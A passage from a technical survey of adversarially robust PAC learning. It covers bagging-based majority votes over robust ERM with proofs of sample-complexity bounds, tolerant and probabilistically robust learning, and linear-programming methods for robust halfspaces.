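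B = E over (x, y) of [ Pr_S( ĥ_S(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ) ].

B is the expected robust risk of a single robust ERM, where the adversary picks z after seeing ĥ_S. In A, the adversary must choose one z for each example before S is drawn. By the lower bound for proper learners, B can stay above a constant at every sample size, but A is always of order d/m up to a logarithm.

H₁₀ illustrates the difference. It has 30 inputs, and each member fails on 10 of them. After a sample has revealed 10 inputs, 184,756 members remain consistent with it. If robust ERM picks one of these at random, the chosen member fails on a given unseen input with probability 1/2. But it fails there only at a private point, and each private point causes an error in only one of the remaining members. The best fixed z therefore causes an error with probability about 0.000005.

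To bound A in general, we fix a map φ that selects one perturbation φ(x) in U(x) for every x. Replacing each x by φ(x) gives an ordinary learning problem. The functions x ↦ h(φ(x)) have VC dimension at most d, and robust ERM classifies φ(x) correctly for every training example because it is correct on all of U(x). Ordinary VC theory then bounds the average error at φ(x). We can choose φ(x) to be the perturbation in U(x) that robust ERM is most likely to misclassify over the draw of the sample, since this choice does not depend on which sample is drawn. This argument does not work for B, because the worst z for ĥ_S changes with S, so φ would not be fixed.

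Montasser uses a slightly stronger form of this bound, which controls the average of the squared probability and so avoids the logarithm. If a(x, y) denotes the supremum inside A, then the probability that a(x, y) is at least θ is at most of order d/(θ²m).

A learner cannot draw new samples from D, so it resamples the data it has. Suppose some member of H makes no robust error on m examples, and let D be the uniform distribution over them. A bootstrap sample of m − 1 draws omits any given example i with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. If the vote trained without example i makes a robust error on it, at least half of the robust ERMs trained on samples that omit i err at the same z. These ERMs come from at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, of all bootstrap samples. By the bound on a(x, y), the vote can therefore make such an error on at most order d of the m examples.

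### Binomial bagging and the proof of the 60d bound

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same realizable rate by another method, in work posted in September 2026. Their learner, binomial bagging, runs robust ERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the m training examples and takes a majority vote with equal weights, which corresponds to keeping each example independently with probability 1/2. The proof uses only counting and the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

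Fix m examples on which some member of H has no robust error. For each i, train the vote on the other m − 1 examples and test it on (x_i, y_i). Let q be the number of these tests in which the vote makes a robust error. For each such error, choose a witness z_i in U(x_i), a point at which that vote is wrong.

The first count shows that many subsets produce many errors. Half of the 2^m subsets omit example i, and at least half of those yield a robust ERM that errs at z_i, because their vote does. Each witness therefore fools at least a quarter of all subsets, and a random subset errs on at least q/4 witnesses on average. No subset errs on more than q. If p is the fraction of subsets that err on at least q/5 witnesses, then

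q/4 ≤ p·q + (1 − p)·q/5,

which gives p ≥ 1/16.

The second count shows that these subsets cannot all produce different errors. The witnesses are q fixed points, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, members of H produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on them (for q ≥ d ≥ 1). Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least

2^m / (16·(eq/d)^d)

subsets.

On the other hand, a robust ERM trained on a subset containing example i is right on all of U(x_i), including z_i. Every subset that produces a given pattern must therefore omit all the examples on whose witnesses the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 such examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets omit them all. Comparing the two counts gives

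2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality bounds q. It fails at q = 60d. For d = 1, the left side is then 4,096 and the right side about 2,610. Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that q is at most 60d. The constant 60 covers the worst case, d = 1. For d = 10, the inequality limits q to 348, while 60d is 600.

A fresh example from D is interchangeable with the training examples, so the expected robust risk of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is at most 60d/m. The proof uses the perturbation sets only through the witnesses, and each example has only one witness, however large U(x) is, so neither the size of U(x) nor the VC dimension of the robust loss class appears in the bound.

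For H_m, the same reasoning gives a much smaller number. Only one classifier errs at each witness, so that classifier must be the output for at least a quarter of all subsets. At most four classifiers can meet this condition. A classifier that fails on r of the training examples is the output only for subsets that omit all r, which make up a fraction 2^(−r) of all subsets, so r is at most 2. So q is at most 4 × 2 = 8, whatever the tie-breaking rule. For m = 1,000, the expected robust risk of the vote after 1,000 examples is at most 8/1,001, or about 0.8%, whereas every proper learner has an expected robust risk of at least 25% on some distribution.

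### High confidence and a vote that can be computed

The 60d bound controls the average over samples. Markov's inequality alone would turn it into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but with a factor 1/δ in place of log(1/δ). Both 2026 proofs avoid the 1/δ factor with a technique that Aden-Ali and colleagues developed for ordinary learning. For every t from about m/4 to m − 1, the learner forms a vote from the first t examples, so example t + 1 can test that vote on data it has not used. A concentration inequality for such sequences shows that the average robust risk of these votes is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. A majority vote over all of them has robust risk at most twice this average.

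Exact binomial bagging needs 2^m calls to robust ERM, so Hanneke and Shaeiri sample subsets at random, and about d* + log(m/δ) subsets are enough for each t. Montasser draws a new t for every bootstrap sample, so one round of sampling covers all values of t and the total is only d* + log(1/δ). Sampling shifts the vote shares slightly, which could change the outcome of a close vote. Both proofs allow for this by also counting examples on which the vote is right but a sizeable minority of its members err at the same perturbation. The number of such examples is still only of order d.

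| Learner | Examples needed (realizable) | Calls to robust ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, 2019 | d·d*/ε, up to logarithms | m^O(d) |
| One-inclusion graph, 2022 | g/ε, up to logarithms | none |
| Bootstrap bagging, 2026 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | d* + log(1/δ) |
| Binomial bagging, 2026 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | d* + log(m/δ) for each t, if sampled |

The two bagging methods can make all their calls in parallel because no call depends on another's result. Boosting must run its rounds in sequence, since each round reweights the data according to the errors of the previous rounds.

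Any learner needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, even when U(x) contains only x, so the bagging rate is optimal up to a constant in the worst case over perturbation maps. The bagging bound also removes the dependence on k from the d·log k bound for perturbation sets of at most k points, though only for an improper learner.

### The agnostic setting

The counting argument fails without realizability because robust ERM may err on examples it was trained on, so a subset that produces an error at z_i may still contain example i.

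Montasser uses a reduction from the 2019 paper. The learner runs robust ERM once on the full sample, keeps the examples on which the resulting predictor makes no robust error, and boosts bootstrap bagging on those. This gives an excess robust risk of order √((d·log²m + log(1/δ))/m) and takes about d*·(log m + log(1/δ)) calls.

Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithms by comparing the examples in a random subset with those outside it. For each example i, let p_i be the maximum, over z in U(x_i), of the fraction of robust ERMs trained without i that err at z, and let z_i be a point that attains this maximum. Let r be the smallest number of robust errors that any member of H makes on the sample.

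Draw a random subset. Its robust ERM makes no more robust errors on the examples kept than the best classifier for the full sample does, and that classifier has on average r/2 errors among them. So the expected number of kept examples with an error at the witness is at most r/2. Among the omitted examples, the expected number is half the sum of the p_i. The difference between the two counts is a sum of the errors with random signs, +1 for omitted and −1 for kept. On m fixed witnesses, a class of VC dimension d can fit random signs only up to order √(dm). Doubling everything gives

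Σ p_i ≤ r + C·√(dm)

for a constant C. Divided by m, this is the best empirical robust risk in H plus an excess of order √(d/m), which is the ordinary agnostic rate.

However, the p_i are vote shares, and the learner must output a classifier. A majority vote errs on example i when p_i reaches 1/2, so it makes at most 2·Σ p_i errors. The factor of 2 is harmless in the realizable setting, but in the agnostic setting it would double the benchmark. If the best classifier in H has a robust risk of 10%, the guarantee would be about 20% even with unlimited data.

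Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore use the share of members that output +1 as a score and learn a threshold u for it. The resulting classifier outputs +1 when the score is at least u. On a positive example, it makes a robust error when u exceeds the smallest score in U(x). If u is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the probability of this error equals the largest share of wrong votes in U(x). So the expected robust risk of a random threshold is the average of this share, with no factor of 2, and the best threshold does at least as well. Choosing u is a learning problem of VC dimension 1. The algorithm uses two thirds of the data to build the score, averaged over a range of t, and the last third to choose u.

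A refinement of the bound on Σ p_i then gives the final guarantee. Writing R* for the smallest robust risk in H and L for d + log(1/δ), the output satisfies

R(ĥ) ≤ R* + C·( √(R*·L/m) + L/m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For R* = 0 this is the realizable rate, and in general it is at most of the agnostic order √(L/m). A small R* lies between the two. With L/m = 0.0001 and R* = 0.01, the bracket is 0.0011, compared with 0.01 for √(L/m). The same bound is optimal in ordinary learning, so it cannot improve here either, except in the constant.

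### Why the number of calls depends on d*

In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three ERMs trained on separate data attains the optimal expected rate. Montasser proved that robust learning can require a number of robust ERM calls exponential in the VC dimension d. For every d and every sample size m, there are a perturbation map and a collection of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner making at most d* − 1 such calls can fail: for some class in the collection and some realizable distribution, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds however the learner combines the classifiers it receives and however large m is.

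The case d = 1, with d* = 3, contains the main idea. The class has a very large number of classifiers f₁, f₂, f₃, …. There are two kinds of point. At the first kind, at most one classifier outputs −1 and the rest output +1. At the second kind, the labels are reversed. A positive example can be perturbed to points of the first kind, and a negative example to points of the second. For almost every classifier, each perturbation set contains a point where that classifier is the exception, but it never contains such a point for the target. The target therefore has zero robust risk, while every other classifier has a robust risk above 0.999.

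Suppose two calls return f₁ and f₂. Let a be the point where only f₁ outputs −1, and b the point where only f₂ outputs +1.

| Point | Correct label | f₁ | f₂ | Every other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| b | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The two returned classifiers give the same outputs at a as at b, so the learner cannot tell from them which point should be +1. The training sample does not reveal this for most of the input space either, because the space consists of many copies of the same set of points, shuffled independently within each copy, and most copies never occur in the sample. On an unseen copy the learner can only guess, and its expected robust risk is above 0.49. With a third classifier, the majority vote of f₁, f₂ and f₃ would label every perturbation correctly, including a and b. Each classifier fails on more than 99.9% of examples, but at most one of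 them errs at any given perturbation.

For general d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers may err at each perturbation, so a majority vote over 2^(d+1) − 1 different classifiers is always right. With one fewer classifier, the learner can again face two points it cannot tell apart.

The theorem applies to learners that can access the class only through robust ERM. It does not cover the one-inclusion learner, which has a full description of H and U and never calls robust ERM. For classes such as halfspaces, where d* is of the same order as d, the lower bound does not rule out an efficient majority vote.

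### From efficient robust ERM to efficient learning

This and the upper bound make robust ERM a useful subroutine even where it fails as a learning rule. If d* is polynomial in d, as it is for halfspaces and for feed-forward networks of threshold units, then an efficient algorithm for robust ERM gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting. Every call uses a sample that some member of H classifies robustly, so the subroutine only has to find a robustly consistent classifier.

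In the agnostic setting, Montasser also assumes that one can efficiently evaluate the robust loss of a given member of H. Hanneke and Shaeiri's threshold method requires a harder computation, because it must find the highest or lowest score over U(x) for each held-out example, and the score is an average over many classifiers.

If a class with polynomial d* has no efficient robust learner, then no efficient algorithm finds robustly consistent classifiers for it. But a proof that robust ERM is intractable does not rule out efficient robust learning, because another learning rule may succeed without computing a robust ERM.

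### Returning to a single classifier

For classes with a finite projection number k, the proper learner described earlier outputs a single member of H instead of the majority vote used in binomial bagging. Bousquet and colleagues had proved for ordinary learning that a sample of order k²·(d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε suffices. Hanneke and Shaeiri found a smaller order, (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε. For k = d = 10 and δ = 0.05, it is about 11 times smaller, ignoring constants.

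A majority vote over different t would again produce a classifier outside the class, so the high-confidence step has to change. At least half of the proper classifiers obtained for the different t have at most twice the average robust risk. The learner therefore picks about log(1/δ) of them at random and returns the one with the fewest robust errors on held-out data.

### What remains open

The 2026 rates are optimal for the worst perturbation map, but a particular pair (H, U) can be much easier to learn, as when U(x) is the whole input space. The dimension g determines the realizable sample complexity of each pair up to logarithmic factors, but its definition ranges over all ways of directing a graph. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that a simpler quantity determines the sample complexity in the same way. This quantity is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has, in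 every dataset, an edge at each of the n examples, and it equals d when U(x) = {x}. Hanneke and Shaeiri list the conjecture as open. Bagging cannot be optimal for every pair, because it is local in the sense of the 2022 counterexample.

It is also unknown whether voting improves adversarial training in practice. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting over approximate robust ERMs could reduce robust overfitting, but neither 2026 paper reports experiments. The realizable proof uses only the fact that a robust ERM is correct on every perturbation of its training examples. Large networks such as the VGG-19 of Xiao and colleagues come close to this on their training images, at least against the attacks used to test them. But the bound 60d/m is informative only when m exceeds 60d, and for such networks d is far larger than the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Each member of a binomial vote would also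 train on only half of those images. Any gain on image data would therefore require the networks to err on different perturbations, as happens in H_m, and only experiments can establish whether they do.

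## Relaxed targets under which robust ERM succeeds

Robust ERM works for more classes and perturbation maps if its target is easier than the best robust risk in H. One way to relax the target is to compare the learner with classifiers evaluated on larger perturbation sets, and another is to tolerate errors on a small fraction of each perturbation set.

### Tolerant learning

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, introduced the first relaxation for balls. Let U(x) be the ball of radius r around x and V(x) the ball of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance. Writing R_U and R_V for the two robust risks, a tolerant learner must achieve, with probability at least 1 − δ,

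R_U(ĥ) ≤ inf over h in H of R_V(h) + ε.

For example, with γ = 0.25, a learner tested at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is compared with the best classifier in H at radius 10/255. In the tolerantly realizable setting, some member of H has zero robust risk at the larger radius.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* defends this target by arguing that users rarely care about the exact radius. The guarantee is weaker by the difference between the best values of R_V and R_U, which can be large. For example, the linear classifier w = (3, −1) has a worst-case margin of 2 − 4r on the point (1, 1). The margin is 0.2 at r = 0.45. With γ = 0.2, the benchmark radius is 0.54, where the margin is −0.16. If all the data lie at this point and H contains only w, the robust risk is 0 but the benchmark is 1, so the guarantee is vacuous.

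### A controllable loss between two robust losses

With tolerance, uniform convergence no longer has to hold for the robust loss itself. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, isolate the reason in a lemma that they call sandwich uniform convergence. Suppose that three losses with values in [0, 1] satisfy ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ′ ≤ ℓ₂ for every classifier and example, and that uniform convergence holds for ℓ′. Let ĥ minimise the empirical average of ℓ₂, and let h₀ minimise its expectation. Then, with high probability,

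R₁(ĥ) ≤ R′(ĥ) ≤ R′_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R₂,S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R₂,S(h₀) + ε/2 ≤ R₂(h₀) + ε.

The second inequality uses uniform convergence for ℓ′. The last one concerns a single fixed classifier, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough. The learner minimises ℓ₂ and never has to compute ℓ′, which may exist only in the proof.

For tolerant learning, ℓ₁ is the robust loss on U and ℓ₂ is the robust loss on V. A natural choice for ℓ′ is the robust loss on a finite set C(x) inside V(x). If C(x) has at most k points, the loss class of ℓ′ has VC dimension of order d·log k. An error in C(x) is also an error in V(x), so ℓ′ ≤ ℓ₂. The inequality ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ′ requires every classifier with an error in U(x) to also have one in C(x). This fails for classifiers with isolated errors, such as the h_p on the line.

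### Robust ERM on enlarged sets

*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* excludes such isolated errors with a condition on H. A class is a-regular if, for every h in H and every point x, some closed ball of radius a contains x and has a single label under h. The ball need not be centred at x, so points next to the decision boundary can also satisfy the condition. Halfspaces are regular for every a, because a ball of any size fits on either side of the boundary. Sufficiently smooth curved boundaries also qualify. If every point within distance a of the boundary has a unique nearest boundary point, the classifier is a/2-regular. Sharp corners violate the condition, because a ball of fixed radius inside a wedge cannot reach the tip. Networks with the activation max(0, t) have piecewise linear boundaries, usually with corners, so they are not regular in general.

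The perturbation set U(x), by contrast, can be any subset of ℝⁿ with diameter at most Δ. Let U_t(x) be the set of points within Euclidean distance t of U(x), and let s be the total slack (s = γr for balls). The algorithm, TolRERM, has three steps.

1. Draw t uniformly between b and s, where b = εδs/7.
2. Draw the training sample.
3. Return the member of H with the fewest robust errors when the perturbation sets are U_t(x).

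To construct C(x), one covers U_t(x) with balls of radius b/2 and keeps the centres that lie in U_t(x). Suppose h errs at some z in U_{t−b}(x). By regularity, h gives the same wrong label throughout some ball of radius b/2 that contains z. This ball lies inside U_t(x), and some point of C(x) lies within b/2 of its centre, so h errs at that point too. The robust loss on C is therefore between the losses on U_{t−b} and U_t.

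The random t makes these two outer losses nearly interchangeable. The smallest empirical robust risk in H is nondecreasing in t and lies between 0 and 1, so its average increase over a window of width b is at most εδ/6. By Markov's inequality, the increase from t − b to t exceeds ε/3 with probability at most δ/2.

C(x) has on the order of (Δ/b)ⁿ points, and its logarithm enters the sample size, which is of order

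d·n·log(nΔ/(εδs))/ε².

The sandwich lemma makes the random radius unnecessary. Raman and colleagues run robust ERM directly on the larger sets, under a similar condition on the perturbations. If the class is s/2-regular, one can use the losses on U and U_s as the outer pair and cover U_s(x) with balls of radius s/2. A sample of order (d·n·log(2 + Δ/s) + log(1/δ))/ε² is then enough, and the first logarithm does not contain ε or δ.

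These results apply to H_W, the halfspaces at bounded distance from the origin, for which proper learning fails without tolerance. But on the hard distributions from that proof, tolerance makes learning possible by making the target almost trivial. Each perturbation set in these distributions is a union of small regions on a sphere, and each region belongs to m of the 3m sets. Suppose the regions have similar sizes and 1% of them lie within distance s of any given point on the sphere. At most 11 of the 3m perturbation sets can miss all of these nearby regions, because less than (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, of the possible choices of m sets exclude 12 given ones. Every halfspace in H_W outputs +1 somewhere on the sphere, so once the perturbation sets grow by s, that halfspace fails on all but at most 11 examples. For m = 100, the data distribution covers 200 inputs, so the benchmark is at least 189/200.

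For classes that are not regular, *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* covers U_t(x) with small balls and uses the whole balls in place of their centres. The sample bound keeps its form, except that d becomes the largest VC dimension, over all radii, of the robust loss class for balls of a fixed radius. This quantity is infinite for some classes of VC dimension 1. The covering argument reduces tolerant learning for arbitrary perturbation sets to uniform convergence for balls.

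### Perturbation sets known only through samples

TolRERM assumes a way to minimise robust risk over the enlarged sets. In 2023, Ashtiani and colleagues had assumed only that the learner can draw random points from U(x), which is easy for balls. For arbitrary sets, random draws may give too little information about the set.

The counterexample in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* has two data points with opposite labels. In the first case, their perturbation sets are two large, separate balls. In the second, each ball has a small extra ball attached, which makes the two sets overlap. The class contains two halfspaces. One has its boundary midway between the data points, so it is perfect in the first case and fails on both points in the second. The other outputs −1 around both points, so it fails on the positive point in either case. To choose correctly, the learner must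 find out whether the extra balls exist, which takes on the order of (Δ/s)ⁿ draws. In ten dimensions with Δ = 100s, a single draw hits an extra ball with probability below 10⁻¹².

The theorem is stated for all learners, but its proof covers only learners that return one of the two halfspaces. A halfspace with its boundary shifted slightly to one side, past the overlap, matches the benchmark in both cases. The proof therefore establishes the exponential bound only for proper learners.

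### Nearly proper learners

Without regularity, proper tolerant learning can be impossible even at VC dimension 1, as the earlier class with converging sequences of private points shows. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* addresses this by running robust ERM once and then smoothing the result.

The first algorithm, RERM-and-Smooth, finds a robust ERM ĥ for the larger balls V(x). At a test input z, it outputs the majority label of ĥ over W(z), the ball of radius γr around z. Smoothing turns every member of the hard class into a constant classifier, because the private points have zero volume. This classifier is correct on all the hard distributions but does not belong to the class.

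The general proof again places a finite set between two losses. If the smoothed classifier errs at z in U(x), then ĥ errs on at least half of W(z). This ball lies inside V(x) and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))ⁿ of its volume. Errors that occupy a fixed fraction of V(x) are easier to catch than isolated ones: by standard VC theory, V(x) contains a finite set C(x) that meets every such error region of every classifier in H. Hence

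ℓ_U(smoothed ĥ) ≤ ℓ_C(ĥ) ≤ ℓ_V(ĥ),

and in the tolerantly realizable setting a sample of order

(d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε

suffices, up to logarithmic factors. On CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and γ = 0.25, the term n·log₂(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,100, so the bound is thousands of times larger than for ordinary learning.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* gives an agnostic version only for a modified learner that requires knowledge of C. The lemma of Raman and colleagues, applied with the three losses in the last display as ℓ₁, ℓ′ and ℓ₂, shows that the unmodified algorithm has an agnostic guarantee without this knowledge, with ε² in place of ε.

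A second algorithm, RERM-and-Discretize, covers the whole space with a grid so that every point is within γr of a grid point. It runs robust ERM, counting only errors at grid points in V(x), to obtain ĥ, then gives each test input the label ĥ assigns to the nearest grid point. If the resulting predictor errs at z in U(x), the grid point nearest to z lies in V(x) and ĥ mislabels it. This makes a volume argument unnecessary, and the bound loses its log d term but gains an n·log n term inside the bracket.

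Both outputs are improper, but they stay close to a single member of H. Discretising only moves the decision boundary onto the edges of nearby grid cells. The first tolerant learners, by contrast, either were more complicated or needed far more data. Ashtiani and colleagues reported in 2023 that one approach trained on perturbed data and smoothed the predictions, with a sample size exponential in the dimension of the space, and that another used a compression scheme to make the dependence linear.

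Tolerance also simplifies learning from unlabelled data. In the realizable setting, the 2025 learner tries every labelling of an unlabelled sample, keeps one robust ERM for each labelling that some classifier fits robustly, and then uses labelled data to choose among them. The number of labels it needs depends mainly on the largest number of balls V(x) that H can label in every possible way while giving each ball a single label. This number of balls is at most d and can be much smaller. But the procedure may need exponentially many calls to robust ERM, and its agnostic version guarantees only that the risk is at most three times the benchmark risk, plus ε.

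### Robustness to most perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the loss instead of the benchmark. They argue that training against the worst perturbation can be overly conservative and reduce ordinary accuracy. Given a probability measure on each U(x), such as the uniform one, let q(h; x, y) be the probability that h gives a label other than y to a point drawn from U(x). At level ρ, the probabilistically robust loss is 1 if q(h; x, y) > ρ and 0 otherwise.

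The classifier w = (3, −1) is not robust on (1, 1) at ℓ∞ radius 0.6, but it errs on only 1.9% of the square around that point, so its loss at level ρ = 0.02 is 0. Ignoring a small share of perturbations changes the problem far more in high dimensions. For a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, a worst-case ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by about 55·r‖w‖₂, while 99% of uniformly random perturbations lower it by less than 1.4·r‖w‖₂. Robustness at level 0.01 therefore requires only about one fortieth of the margin that worst-case robustness requires. A classifier with only this smaller margin may offer little protection against an attacker who searches for the worst input.

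Proper learning can still fail under this weaker loss. For every ρ below 1, Raman and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn at level ρ, with ℓp balls and uniform measures. Single private points have zero volume and no longer affect the loss, so the construction uses private regions with small positive volume. Each ball also contains a region, filling exactly a fraction ρ of its volume, that every classifier in the class labels incorrectly. A classifier without a private region in the ball therefore has q = ρ and loss 0, while one with a private region there has q just above ρ and loss 1. The earlier counting argument then applies.

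The obstacle to uniform convergence is the jump in the loss at ρ. Raman and colleagues prove that uniform convergence holds for any loss that is a function of q with slope at most L, with a sample of order (d·L²·log(L/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². Talagrand's contraction lemma applies because the loss depends only on the single number q. Since q is an average over perturbations, the complexity of the class is at most the average complexity of H on randomly perturbed samples, which VC theory bounds.

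To return to the original loss, Raman and colleagues compare the learner with the best classifier at a stricter level ρ* < ρ. Between the two losses they place a ramp:

ℓ′ = min(1, max(0, (q − ρ*)/(ρ − ρ*))).

It is 0 up to ρ*, rises linearly and reaches 1 at ρ, so it is at least the loss at level ρ and at most the loss at level ρ*. Its slope is 1/(ρ − ρ*). By the sandwich lemma, minimising the empirical loss at level ρ* gives a risk at level ρ within ε of the best risk at level ρ*, with a sample of order

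(d/(ρ − ρ*)² · log(1/((ρ − ρ*)ε)) + log(1/δ))/ε².

For ρ = 0.02 and ρ* = 0.01, the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)² is 10,000. On the hard class, every classifier errs on at least a fraction ρ of each ball, so the benchmark is 1 at any stricter level and this guarantee is again trivial.

When ρ* = 0, the result applies to ordinary robust ERM. For any fixed measure on the perturbations, which the learner need not know, robust ERM's risk at level ρ is within ε of the best worst-case robust risk in H. This requires a sample of order d/(ρ²ε²), up to logarithms and the confidence term, with no regularity condition and no dependence on n. Robust ERM may therefore fail against the worst perturbation and still return a classifier that withstands most of them. On the 2019 class, for instance, the classifier's errors within each ball occur at isolated points, which have zero volume.

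In the realizable setting, a simpler argument shows that less data suffices. If we replace each training input with one random perturbation of it, robust ERM classifies all the perturbed inputs correctly. By ordinary PAC theory, the expected value of q on a fresh example is therefore at most ρε once m is of order (d·log(1/(ρε)) + log(1/δ))/(ρε). By Markov's inequality, q then exceeds ρ with probability at most ε. For ρ = ε = 0.1, the leading factor is 100 instead of 10,000.

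### What a single classifier still offers

Tolerant learning first attracted attention because it needed far fewer examples than the best bounds for exact robust learning required. The 2026 voting methods remove that advantage. Montasser points out that bagging eliminates both n and γ from the realizable bound, and Hanneke and Shaeiri eliminate them in the agnostic setting. Voting methods are also measured against the best classifier on U, a harder target than the best on V.

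| Method | Benchmark | Output | Calls to robust ERM | Main term of the sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, realizable | U | majority vote | order d* + log(1/δ) | d/ε |
| Robust ERM, regular class | U_s | member of H | 1 | d·n·log(2 + Δ/s)/ε² |
| RERM-and-Smooth, realizable | balls of radius (1 + γ)r | smoothed member of H | 1 | d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ))/ε |
| Robust ERM, tested at level ρ | U | member of H | 1 | d/(ρ²ε²), up to logarithms |

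The relaxed methods still require less computation because they call robust ERM once, while exact robust learning can require d* calls. The difference matters when each call involves adversarially training a large network.

A proper output also takes less computation to use and is easier to check. A vote must evaluate all its members on every test input. The dual-norm formula gives the exact worst margin for a single halfspace, but it does not extend to a vote over many halfspaces. RERM-and-Smooth loses part of this advantage because it must compute the majority label over a whole ball at every test input. In practice one would estimate that majority from random points, and the estimate can be wrong where the two labels are nearly balanced.

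It is open whether a nearly proper learner can also avoid the dependence on n. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* raises this question for γ = 1, where the benchmark radius is twice the test radius. Its proof has to cover all of V(x), which takes about (1 + 1/γ)ⁿ balls of radius γr. Covering only U(x) would take about (1/γ)ⁿ, which is 1 at γ = 1, but no known argument shows that this smaller cover is enough.

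## Halfspaces: when robust ERM can be computed

The guarantees for robust ERM, and for the votes and relaxed learners built on it, bound the number of examples and calls but not the time each call takes. For halfspaces, that time depends mainly on whether the sample is robustly separable, meaning that some halfspace correctly labels every allowed perturbation of every training example. If the sample is robustly separable, an algorithm can find such a halfspace in polynomial time for many practical perturbation sets. If it is not, minimising the number of robust errors exactly is NP-hard, and the known approximation algorithms are fast only when the perturbation radius is large.

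### Evaluating the robust loss and minimising it

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three Boolean variables or their negations, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Checking one assignment is quick, but N variables have 2^N assignments. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and 3-SAT is NP-hard.

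Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, but most researchers believe it. Bill Gasarch, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons. Many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, and such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP. He finds the second reason more compelling.

Robust ERM requires evaluating the robust loss of a given classifier on an example and minimising the number of robust errors over the class. For halfspaces under ℓp attack, the dual-norm formula makes evaluation easy but does not help much with minimisation. For richer classes, such as quadratic classifiers, even evaluation can be intractable.

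### The realizable case as a linear program

Let n be the number of input coordinates, and let the adversary change each of them by at most r. A halfspace w is robustly consistent with the sample if y_i(w·x_i) > r‖w‖_1 for every i. The ℓ1 norm is not linear in w, but a standard substitution removes it. Write w = u − v, where u and v have no negative entries, and look for u and v with

y_i((u − v)·x_i) − r · Σ_j (u_j + v_j) ≥ 1 for i = 1, …, m.

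This is a linear program with 2n variables. Every solution gives a robustly consistent w, because Σ(u_j + v_j) is at least ‖u − v‖_1. Conversely, any robustly consistent w gives a solution: put its positive entries in u and the absolute values of its negative entries in v, then scale both up until the smallest worst margin is at least 1. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming therefore compute robust ERM in this case. (A bias term adds one unrestricted variable and changes nothing else.)

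Take three examples in the plane: (1, 3) with label +1, (−3, 1) with label −1, and (−2, −2) with label −1. At r = 1.5, three halfspaces that classify every unperturbed point correctly have the following worst margins.

| w | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | (−2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Only (2, 1) is robust on all three. Doubling it raises the smallest worst-case margin to 1, so u = (4, 2) and v = (0, 0) solve the program.

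The largest radius at which a solution exists is just below 5/3. For any w, two thirds of the margin on the first example plus one third of the margin on the second is

(2/3)(w₁ + 3w₂) + (1/3)(3w₁ − w₂) = (5/3)(w₁ + w₂) ≤ (5/3)‖w‖_1.

At least one of the two margins is therefore at most (5/3)‖w‖_1, so no halfspace is robust on both examples at r = 5/3. Linear programming duality guarantees that a short proof of this kind exists whenever the program has no solution.

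Other norms need only small changes. Under ℓ1 attack the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, which linear inequalities can also express. Under ℓ2 attack the constraints are convex instead of linear. A hard-margin support vector machine returns the halfspace that withstands the largest ℓ2 radius, because it minimises ‖w‖_2 subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for all i.

### Separation oracles and the ellipsoid method

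In *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020) extend this result to general perturbation sets. They credit Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan with the first efficient algorithm for the ℓ∞ case.

The sets U(x) need not be convex, because a halfspace is robust on U(x) exactly when it is robust on the convex hull of U(x), the set of all weighted averages of its points. If y(w·z) is positive for every z in U(x), it is also positive for every weighted average of these points. The converse holds because the hull contains U(x). A list of k rotated copies of an image therefore has the same robust loss as its convex hull, and a linear program needs only one inequality per copy. The same argument covers halfspaces over features φ(x), where the set φ(U(x)) may have a complicated shape.

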